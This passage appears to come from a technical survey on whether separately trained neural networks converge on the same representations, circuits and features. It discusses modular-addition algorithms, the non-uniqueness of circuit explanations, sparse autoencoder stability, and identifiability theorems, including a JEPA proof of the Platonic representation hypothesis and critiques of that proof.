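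### What the experiments found

The first experiment varied $L$ directly. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds to compress handwritten digits into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The activation function multiplied negative values by a number $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero, and the weight matrices preserved lengths. The decoder could therefore distort distances by a factor of at most $1/\alpha^3$, which is about 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 8 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Pairs with less measured distortion matched better after a rigid motion, even when the reconstructions were poor. The researchers estimated the distortion by averaging over sampled points, but the pattern was similar when they used the largest sampled value.

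They then compared pairs of pretrained models and fitted several kinds of map from one model to the other. The table gives the average distance remaining between matching representations, divided by the diameter of the cloud.

| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid motion | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
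| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| Image classifier ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The permutations could also flip signs, and the rigid motions could also rescale uniformly. ICA closed 25% to 59% of the gap between the best permutation and the best rigid motion, so it removed only part of the rotation.

Only the masked autoencoders test the theorem for intermediate layers, because the other two rows compare last-layer representations. For the autoencoders, a rigid motion left two to three times as much error as a linear map, which suggests that the two networks also differ by some stretching. However, the researchers fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data, so the linear map would fit better in any case because it has more adjustable numbers.

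The errors are also hard to judge without a baseline. If the diameter were three times the typical distance between two representations, predicting the mean representation for every input would give an error of about 0.24. The rigid motion's error of 0.150 for Pythia would be a modest improvement on that.

Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, and tested them on batches of cells not used in training. For all six genes, ICA gave a higher AUC than whitening alone, by 0.004 to 0.025, while a random rotation usually lowered it. The axes that ICA finds therefore seem to correspond to something in the cells. But the experiment used only one network, so it does not show whether a retrained network would have the same axes.

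## Does the same behaviour imply the same circuits and features?

Many researchers want to know which steps a network uses to turn an input into an output. They look for its features, which are the internal variables it encodes, and its circuits, which are the sets of neurons and connections that compute with those features. To find features, they often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

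Two networks can produce identical outputs through different steps, as the two ReLU networks with unrelated hidden layers showed. The logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, can also be computed in more than one way. One method checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answer, but only the first computes whether both inputs are true.

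### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied test of which algorithms training produces. In this task, sums wrap around, as when 10 + 3 gives 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms for the task. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

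Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the *frequency*. With $k = 1$, the numbers are in their usual order around the circle. With $k = 17$ and $p = 59$, each step from one number to the next covers 17/59 of a full turn.

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because $\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which needs only addition and scaling. On a twelve-hour clock with $k = 1$, the midpoints are as follows.

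| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 |

The first three sums have the same answer, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, though not all on the same side of the centre. Doubling each midpoint's angle gives 30°, the position of 1 (390° is 30° after a full turn). The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

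The last row shows the algorithm's weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The same weakness appears in the logits for a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still have weak logits. The networks compensate by combining circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles made no mistakes.

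The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. In a transformer, the *attention* mechanism combines information from different tokens using weights that depend on those tokens, so it can multiply one input by another. Zhong and colleagues blended these weights with constant ones in varying proportions. Networks with mostly token-dependent weights learned the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant weights learned the pizza algorithm, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of token-dependent weights to learn the clock algorithm.

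These two algorithms are not the only possible ones. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### Are they really different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza networks differ. They studied the first layer of neurons after attention, before the ReLU, and modelled each neuron as

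$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If $\phi_L = \phi_R$ in every neuron with a given frequency, these neurons all depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, the separate coordinates of $a$ and $b$. The neurons don't encode the clock's sum of angles in either case.

In trained networks, including a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance of such a group of neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network use the midpoint and that the clock does not arise naturally. The four-number version appeared only in networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added or averaged.

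However, the two studies measured different things. Zhong and colleagues compared the final logits, which depended strongly on $a - b$ in the pizza network and much less in the clock network. Two networks could both compute the midpoint in their first layer and still process it differently afterwards. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similar shapes in the later layers too, but the shape of a representation doesn't determine how strongly the logits depend on $a - b$.

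They also treat the two-number and four-number representations as one family, because a linear projection maps the four-number representation to the two-number one. This standard is looser than linear equivalence, which requires an invertible map. No invertible map relates these representations, because the midpoint is the same for 2 + 5 and 5 + 2, whereas the four-number representation differs between them.

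*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the common algorithm more abstractly. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. This description covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention, but it doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses.

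### Why the frequencies can vary

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a clear lead over every other answer. There are 29 distinct frequencies, so there are 118,755 ways to choose five.

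We can show that the task can't favour one frequency over another by relabelling the numbers. Suppose we multiply every number by 2, modulo 59. Addition still works, because $a + b = c$ implies $2a + 2b = 2c$. If we rearrange a network's lookup tables for its inputs and outputs to match, a circle with frequency $k$ becomes a circle with frequency $2k$. The rearranged network has weights of the same size and the same loss over all pairs of numbers. Since 59 is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by choosing the right multiplier.

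Two idealised clock networks with no frequency in common both always give the right answer, but the mean CCA between their last-layer embeddings is 0, because cosine waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. This doesn't contradict the softmax theorem, because the networks give different probabilities to the wrong answers. If we scale up all their logits, the KL divergence between the networks approaches 0 while the CCA stays at 0, as in the permuted models of Nielsen and colleagues.

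### One family with different members

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a *group*. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups to predict the result of combining two elements, $a$ and $b$.

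They propose that the networks convert each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is then

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the clock's logit.

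A group usually has several basic sets of such matrices, and each set gives a separate circuit. For the reorderings of five objects, the simplest set assigns $+1$ to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and $-1$ to those that take an odd number. Other sets use matrices with four, five or six rows. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this group, differing only in their seeds. Most learned two sets, typically the $\pm 1$ set and one with four rows. Some learned other sets or more than two, but none learned the set with six rows.

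Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern *weak universality*, in which the networks use the same general method but differ in their specific features and circuits. Their results are evidence against *strong universality*, the view that all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

Researchers disagree even about the general algorithm these networks learn. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. They found an algorithm built on smaller groups within the full group, which differs from the one Chughtai and colleagues had proposed. Chughtai and colleagues had tested their explanation by deleting parts of a network. Performance collapsed when they deleted the parts their algorithm uses, and deleting the rest did no harm. So either one of the explanations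 is wrong or such tests can't always distinguish between rival explanations.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the usual criteria lead to a unique explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

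For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that carried the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In all, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

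All these explanations describe one network with fixed weights, so the counts measure how permissive the criteria are, not how much networks differ between training runs. The counts also exaggerate the disagreement, because they treat two circuits as separate even if they differ by a single unnecessary connection. But some of the explanations attribute different algorithms to the network, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

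The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

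This makes the evidence for and against universality harder to interpret. Researchers who report different circuits in two networks may have found two valid descriptions of the same computation, while those who report the same circuit in both may have looked only for that one.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, varying only the random starting weights.

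Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one, separately for each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in each. This threshold is demanding because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest of 32,768 others.

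For Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per autoencoder, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Many of these features still had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

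The language model was the same each time, so this instability comes entirely from the autoencoders. Larger autoencoders shared fewer features, while longer training and an older type of autoencoder increased the overlap. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older type and fewer features found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the autoencoder's loss, and conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

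Later work suggests that some properties of autoencoders can be reproducible even when their individual features are not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that when a feature fails to reappear with a new seed, the new autoencoder may still recover the subspace that contains it, using different features. *PhysSAE* (2026) found that autoencoder features had low consistency between seeds in networks trained to solve differential equations. However, a measure of how localised the features' causal effects were remained stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

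Comparing features between two models therefore requires a baseline, which is the share of features that autoencoders trained on the same model have in common. If autoencoders trained on two different models share 30% of their features, that might be the most this method could find even if the models were identical.

### Circuits that recur, and some that don't

Some circuits do recur in larger networks. Chughtai and colleagues cite 2020 work by Olah and colleagues, who found neurons that detect curves, and analogous circuits that drive them, in the early layers of many image models.

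The most systematic comparison of language models is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), which studies *attention heads*, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The team trained 26 kinds of small language model, with 50 seeds for most kinds and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each retrained model, then averaged the similarities.

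In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop was larger in deeper models. These scores may overstate agreement, because each comes from the best match among several candidates and unrelated attention patterns can have a positive similarity. Two heads can also attend to the same tokens but pass on different information about them.

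Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for the heads. The finding is still plausible, since different heads can add up to similar totals.

Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently, made the heads of deeper models much more similar between seeds but barely changed the quality of their predictions. The predictions alone therefore can't explain how similar the heads are.

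Individual runs can also differ more sharply. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a transformer that matched brackets about as accurately as others but used attention in a different layer to do so. This was one seed, so it shows that such alternatives occur but not how often.

Some apparent differences may come only from the choice of coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on experiments with a toy transformer and Pythia-70M, that features and circuits recur up to a rotation. This fits the symmetries of the residual stream, but a rotation can't account for every difference. On a circle with frequency 3, the numbers 0 and 1 are 0.32 apart, while with frequency 17 they are 1.57 apart. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation can move every number from its position on one circle to its position on the other.

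### Which kind of universality is defensible

The evidence supports weak universality in the tasks where researchers understand the solutions best. Networks trained on modular addition use a limited family of solutions, though researchers disagree about how to describe it. Strong universality fails for modular addition because the frequencies vary between networks. In the language models that Bali and colleagues studied, some attention heads recur much more reliably than others.

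Existing identifiability theorems don't establish that trained networks with the same behaviour have the same circuits or features. The softmax theorem covers only the last layer, and Grillo and Montúfar's theorem about hidden layers requires identical outputs for every possible input. But networks that have learned to add modulo 59 need only agree on the most likely answer for 3,481 pairs of numbers.

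An additional preference for a large margin, or lead, for the correct answer might narrow the choice. McCracken and colleagues describe earlier work proving that, in idealised networks with one hidden layer, using every frequency gives the largest margin. Relabelling the numbers leaves the full set of frequencies unchanged, so this preference could produce the same set in every run. However, McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more layers or learned embeddings use far fewer frequencies.

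*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites research on when sparse data uniquely determine their underlying directions. Such a uniqueness result could justify treating one autoencoder's features as the correct ones for a given set of activations. It would not show that a separately trained network has the same features or combines them in the same way.

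## Can identifiability explain convergence across architectures, objectives and modalities?

The softmax theorem can't explain why a vision model resembles a language model, because the two share no labels. For such models, identifiability theory needs the extra premise that one hidden process generates the data for both.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states this premise formally. There is a space of hidden states $z$, and each modality $m$ has a generator $g_m$ that turns a state into an observation $x = g_m(z)$. If $z$ is a scene, one generator might produce a photograph of it and another a caption.

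If a vision model and a language model both recover $z$ up to an invertible linear map, a single linear map turns the representation of every caption into that of its photograph. The weaker of the two guarantees limits how closely the representations must agree. For example, if the vision model recovers $z$ up to a rotation but the language model only up to an invertible linear map, a photograph and its caption can still have different nearest neighbours in their respective models.

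### Theorems that recover the hidden variables

In contrastive learning, a network receives a picture and several candidates, one of which is an altered copy of the picture, and has to identify the copy. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that a network trained on this task can recover the hidden variables. As Reizinger and colleagues describe it, the proof requires an invertible network and hidden variables that are spread evenly over a sphere. It also assumes that altering a picture moves its hidden variables from $z$ to $z'$ with a probability density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, z^\top z')$, where a larger $\kappa$ means smaller changes.

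A short calculation shows why this works. The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of how much more often its members occur together than they would by chance. When the hidden variables evenly cover a sphere, this logarithm equals $\kappa\, z^\top z'$ plus a constant. The network's score is the inner product of two unit-length representations, multiplied by a scaling constant. If that scaling constant equals $\kappa$, the representations must have the same inner products as the hidden variables, so a rotation or reflection relates the two.

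Reizinger, Bizeul and others proved a comparable result for ordinary classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). They showed that if the hidden variables cluster around certain centres, minimising the cross-entropy recovers them up to a linear map.

Reizinger and colleagues base their case for Platonic convergence on results of this kind. However, the two proofs describe the hidden variables differently, so together they imply agreement between contrastive learning and classification only for data that fit both descriptions. The networks may also keep different variables. For example, a contrastive network trained on pictures with altered colours can lose information about colour, which a bird classifier may need.

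Besides the assumptions of unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they list several aspects of practical training that the theory doesn't explain.

| Aspect of training | What the theorems leave out |
|---|---|
| Batch size | No result explains why it matters |
| Training time | Training can stall just short of the optimum with a qualitatively different network |
| Alterations of the input | The theorems model changes to the hidden variables, while real alterations change pixels |
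| Architecture | Few results reflect the architectures in use |
| Objective | Most methods that don't compare a picture with non-matching ones have no guarantee |
| Choice of layer | An earlier layer often works better on new tasks than the last one |

Identifiability theory leaves out architecture, which limits how well it can explain universality. Reizinger and colleagues cite a comparison of ImageNet models in which different objectives often led to similar representations, but less so in vision transformers. A theorem that describes only the optimum can't account for this difference. Reizinger and colleagues propose a "Singular Identifiability Theory" to fill the gaps, but so far it is a research plan with no theorems of its own.

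### The argument from co-occurrence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) treats images and texts as projections of one underlying reality and gives several reasons why models should converge on a representation of it. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that solves many tasks. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Both are reasons to expect similarity to increase with scale, but even a small set of solutions can contain very different ones.

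Their mathematical argument is more specific. It concerns an idealised contrastive learner that trains on events that occur together. The inner product of two of its representations approaches, up to a constant, the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the events:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The PMI is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the argument assumes every sensor is a deterministic bijection, meaning that each event has exactly one observation and each observation has exactly one event. Any two events then occur together as often in pictures as in text, so both modalities have the same PMI values. The vision and language models' representations therefore have the same inner products, so they can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

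The argument fails when a sensor loses information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, and give the example of touch, which can convey shapes but not colours. Suppose a world contains red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes in equal numbers. Objects that occur together have the same colour 90% of the time, but their shapes are independent. For a camera, the PMI is 0.59 for two objects of the same colour and −1.61 for two of different colours. Touch can't detect colour, so for touch the PMI of every pair is 0. A learner that uses the camera and one that uses touch therefore have no shared PMI structure to converge on, even though they observe the same world.

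Agreement between models would also not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that occurs whenever a dog is in view also correlates with the light the dog reflects, and perhaps with horses in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine which of these the state represents. They conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. An identifiability theorem doesn't settle this question, because it takes the hidden variables as given.

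### A theorem for separately trained models

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves agreement between modalities for *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs). A JEPA trains on *positive pairs* of inputs, which should have similar embeddings. It also needs something to stop it from giving every input the same embedding. In the main version of the proof, the embeddings must have a mean of zero and be *whitened*, meaning they have a variance of 1 in every direction.

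The theorem assumes a finite set of world states. Each modality's generator is *injective*, meaning that different states always produce different observations, so each observation determines the state. Any two states must also form a positive pair equally often in every modality. If photographs of two scenes are often paired, their captions must be paired just as often.

Under these assumptions, every modality has the same training problem. Choosing an embedding for each observation amounts to choosing an embedding $h(z) = f_m(g_m(z))$ for each state, and the loss is

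$$\mathcal{L}(h)=\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the states in a positive pair. The generator no longer appears. If this loss has only one solution $h^*$ up to rotation, every optimal network must have found it:

$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h^*(z),$$

where $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. The vision model and the language model therefore differ only by the single rotation or reflection $Q_1 Q_2^\top$.

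The positive pairs determine $h^*$, and the networks agree because they solve the same problem. Unlike the contrastive theorem, this result doesn't require either network to recover the hidden variables.

The remaining question is when the solution is unique. For example, a world might have four equally likely scenes, two on a beach and two in a street. In a positive pair, the second input shows the same scene as the first with probability 0.5, the other scene of the same kind with probability 0.3, and each of the remaining two with probability 0.1.

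A network with a one-dimensional representation can give both beach scenes the value 1 and both street scenes −1. A fifth of the pairs contain a beach scene and a street scene, and each of these has a squared difference of 4, so the loss is 0.8. If the network instead gives 1 to one beach scene and one street scene, and −1 to the other two, the loss is 1.6. The best solution separates beaches from streets, and it is unique except for its sign. A vision model and a language model trained on such pairs would both learn this distinction.

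In general, the solution depends on the matrix $K$ with entries $\pi(z,z')/\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}$, where $\pi(z,z')$ is the probability that a pair contains states $z$ and $z'$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of state $z$. The eigenvalues of $K$ are $1=\mu_0\ge\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, and the best $k$-dimensional embedding uses the eigenvectors for $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$. This embedding is unique up to rotation if there is a *spectral gap*, meaning $\mu_k > \mu_{k+1}$.

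The four-scene world has eigenvalues of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Because of the gap after 0.6, one dimension gives a unique solution. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so with two dimensions the vision model could use its second dimension to distinguish the beach scenes while the language model uses its second to distinguish the street scenes.

Balestriero and LeCun also allow the pairs to differ somewhat between modalities. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings is at most

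$$\frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|,$$

where $\delta$ is the spectral gap and $\|K_1-K_2\|$ is the largest factor by which the difference between the matrices stretches a vector. In the four-scene world with one dimension, the gap is 0.4, so a difference of 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.35. Uncorrelated embeddings would be about 1.41 apart. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

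### Why the choice of pairs matters

A real scene can be photographed and captioned in many ways. Balestriero and LeCun therefore add a *nuisance* to each observation, which is a detail the other modality can't reveal, such as a photograph's camera angle or a caption's wording. Two people's captions of the same scene use different words and have only the scene in common, so the paper calls them *good views*. Two crops of one photograph also share lighting and camera angle, so they are *bad views*.

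A network trained on bad views may use some of its dimensions for the nuisance. If it uses $r$ dimensions this way, its squared distance from any whitened encoder of another modality is at least $2r$ under any rotation.

Language models learn from bad views too, on this account. For a text $x$ and its next token $y$, the softmax loss is

$$-f(x)^\top g(y)+\log\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big).$$

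The first term pulls the text and its continuation together, and the second prevents collapse, so the loss has the form of a JEPA whose pairs come from one document. Because the text and its continuation share an author and style, Balestriero and LeCun predict that language models will align with vision less well than networks trained on good views do. They present this as a prediction to test, because the result about nuisance covers only a single encoder with whitened embeddings.

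### What the experiments found

The simplest test used 29,000 photographs with five captions each. Three text encoders of the same size were trained on the captions. The first learned from positive pairs, which were two different captions of the same photograph. The second learned from masked fragments of a single caption, and the third from next-token prediction. On 1,000 test pictures, their neighbour overlap (mKNN with $k=10$) with DINOv2, a separately trained vision model, was 0.232, 0.132 and 0.122 respectively, where chance is 0.01. When the next-token model received two captions of each photograph together, its overlap rose only to 0.132. Giving the model matching captions together therefore helped much less than using them as positive pairs.

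The largest test used text paired with 940 million web images. Each image had the text from its web page and two captions from an image-captioning model. The table gives the neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs used to test the Platonic hypothesis.

| Text model | Parameters | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
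| Bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

A good-view encoder also reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that good views need 42 times fewer samples. This figure may be too high because they didn't test the next-token model earlier in training, when it may already have reached the same overlap. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the difference is only a factor of 14 when measured in tokens.

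The advantage over the large language models depends on the machine-written captions. The captioning model processes pictures with CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs, so the captions carry information about pictures into the text encoder. In a smaller experiment, the overlap was 0.107 for good views with these captions and 0.060 with only the original web text and a paraphrase of it. The comparisons between objectives on identical texts avoid this problem, although the researchers tuned the training settings only for good views. The result also varied between runs. A fourth seed, with a different regulariser setting, reached only 0.121, and the average over all four was 0.168.

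Even the highest score is far from what the theorem describes. Two models that differ only by a rotation would have an overlap of 1. An overlap of 0.184 means a picture and its caption share fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours.

A direct test of the rotation gives a similar result. Balestriero and LeCun took the 32 leading directions of each caption encoder and of DINOv2, whitened them and found the best rotation between them. The squared error was 33.5 for good views, 39.4 for bad views and 40.3 for next-token prediction. Uncorrelated embeddings would give 64, so the good-view encoder's error was slightly more than half of that. The errors fall in the order the theory predicts, but the good-view encoder and DINOv2 still differ by more than a rotation in these directions.

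The frames of a video clip are different pictures of one scene, so video allowed a test of good views for both pictures and text. The overlap between the vision and text models was 0.067 when the vision model trained on different frames and the text model on different captions. It was 0.059 with good views for text only, 0.043 with good views for pictures only, and 0.039 with good views for neither. DINOv2, which was trained on crops, agreed more with a vision model trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on frames (0.132). This fits the idea that two models are more alike when their positive pairs are more alike, even if those pairs are bad views.

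### Do photographs and captions meet the conditions?

The theorem allows positive pairs that join different states, as in the four-scene world. But Balestriero and LeCun also describe good views as two observations of one scene, and the captions in their pairs describe the same photograph. If every observation reveals the state completely, both members of such a pair have the same state. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) shows that the solution is then no longer unique.

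In the four-scene world, a pair from the same scene has zero loss whatever the scene's embedding. One network could separate beaches from streets, while another gives one beach and one street scene the same value. Both would be optimal, and their embeddings would be uncorrelated. $K$ is now the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and there is no spectral gap. The solution is unique only if the embedding has one dimension fewer than the number of states. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, Li calculates that the solutions form a family with 436 free parameters, only 28 of which come from rotations.

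Real captions also violate injectivity. "A dog on a beach" describes many photographs, so it doesn't reveal which scene its author saw. This loss of information can restore uniqueness within one modality. Different scenes sometimes get the same caption, which links them, and Li proves that the embedding is unique up to rotation if the links have a spectral gap. But photographs contain details that captions omit, so the links between photographs are different. The theory could therefore guarantee that two text encoders agree with each other without guaranteeing that either agrees with a vision model.

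Such links might explain why training on short fragments of captions worked better in the experiments than training on whole captions. With fragments, the right caption ranked first for 24.6% of test pictures under the best rotation, compared with 18.5% for whole captions. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that cutting the captions removes details that the descriptions don't share. Cutting would also make captions of different scenes coincide more often, which would supply some of the links that pairs from a single scene lack.

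Balestriero and LeCun concede that real modalities lose information, that training on limited data relies on the network's inductive biases, and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Except in the video experiment, they trained their vision models on crops, which are bad views by their own definition.

Li disputes the theorem's relevance to the experiments, but not its algebra. The objection doesn't affect the lower bound on the error from nuisance, because that bound doesn't need a spectral gap. However, the bound can show only that two models disagree. For two encoders that ignore nuisance completely, it is 0 even if their embeddings are uncorrelated. The experiments are still evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment. The original paper and Li's note are preprints from late October and November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to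 check the proofs or repeat the experiments.

### Counterexamples for the loss used in practice

The experiments also used a different loss from the one in the uniqueness proof. The proof requires whitened embeddings, but the experiments used a regulariser that pushed the distribution of the embeddings towards a Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun assume that the solution is still unique with this loss. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026), another preprint from November, constructs worlds in which it isn't.

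In the simplest one, there are two scenes with two possible observations each, and the embedding has one dimension. A network that responds only to the scene can produce only two different values, which approximate a Gaussian poorly. A network that also encodes the nuisance can do better. Giving one scene's observations the values 0.1 and 1.3, and the other's −0.1 and −1.3, lowers the total loss from more than 0.417 to less than 0.369. Every optimal network must therefore distinguish the two observations of at least one scene. Swapping the values of those two observations leaves the loss unchanged but gives an embedding that no rotation or reflection can turn into the original.

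Xu also proves that, in a world with 513 scenes and 512 dimensions, nuisance can remain when the embeddings are also whitened, but the proof guarantees only that nuisance accounts for more than 0.015% of the variance. These artificial worlds don't show how much nuisance the regulariser adds when a network trains on real captions.

In another of Xu's experiments, the next token depended on the nuisance as well as the scene. A JEPA with whitened embeddings matched the scene almost perfectly, but a linear classifier trained on its slightly noisy embeddings predicted the token with a loss of 0.674, barely better than the 0.693 of guessing. With the embeddings of a next-token model, the loss was 0.387. Similarly, the wording of a text may be irrelevant to a picture but necessary for predicting the next word. A language model that predicts well has to keep such information, so even with unlimited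 training, its representation would differ from that of a vision model that never sees the text.

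## If different seeds generalise differently, what has converged?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed should be the easiest case for identifiability theory, because they share data, architecture, objective and labels. Yet such runs can score almost equally on ordinary test data and behave very differently on unusual inputs. This raises an objection to the whole explanation, because networks that had converged on one representation should respond to the same input in the same way.

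### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known example comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicted whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the final classifier.

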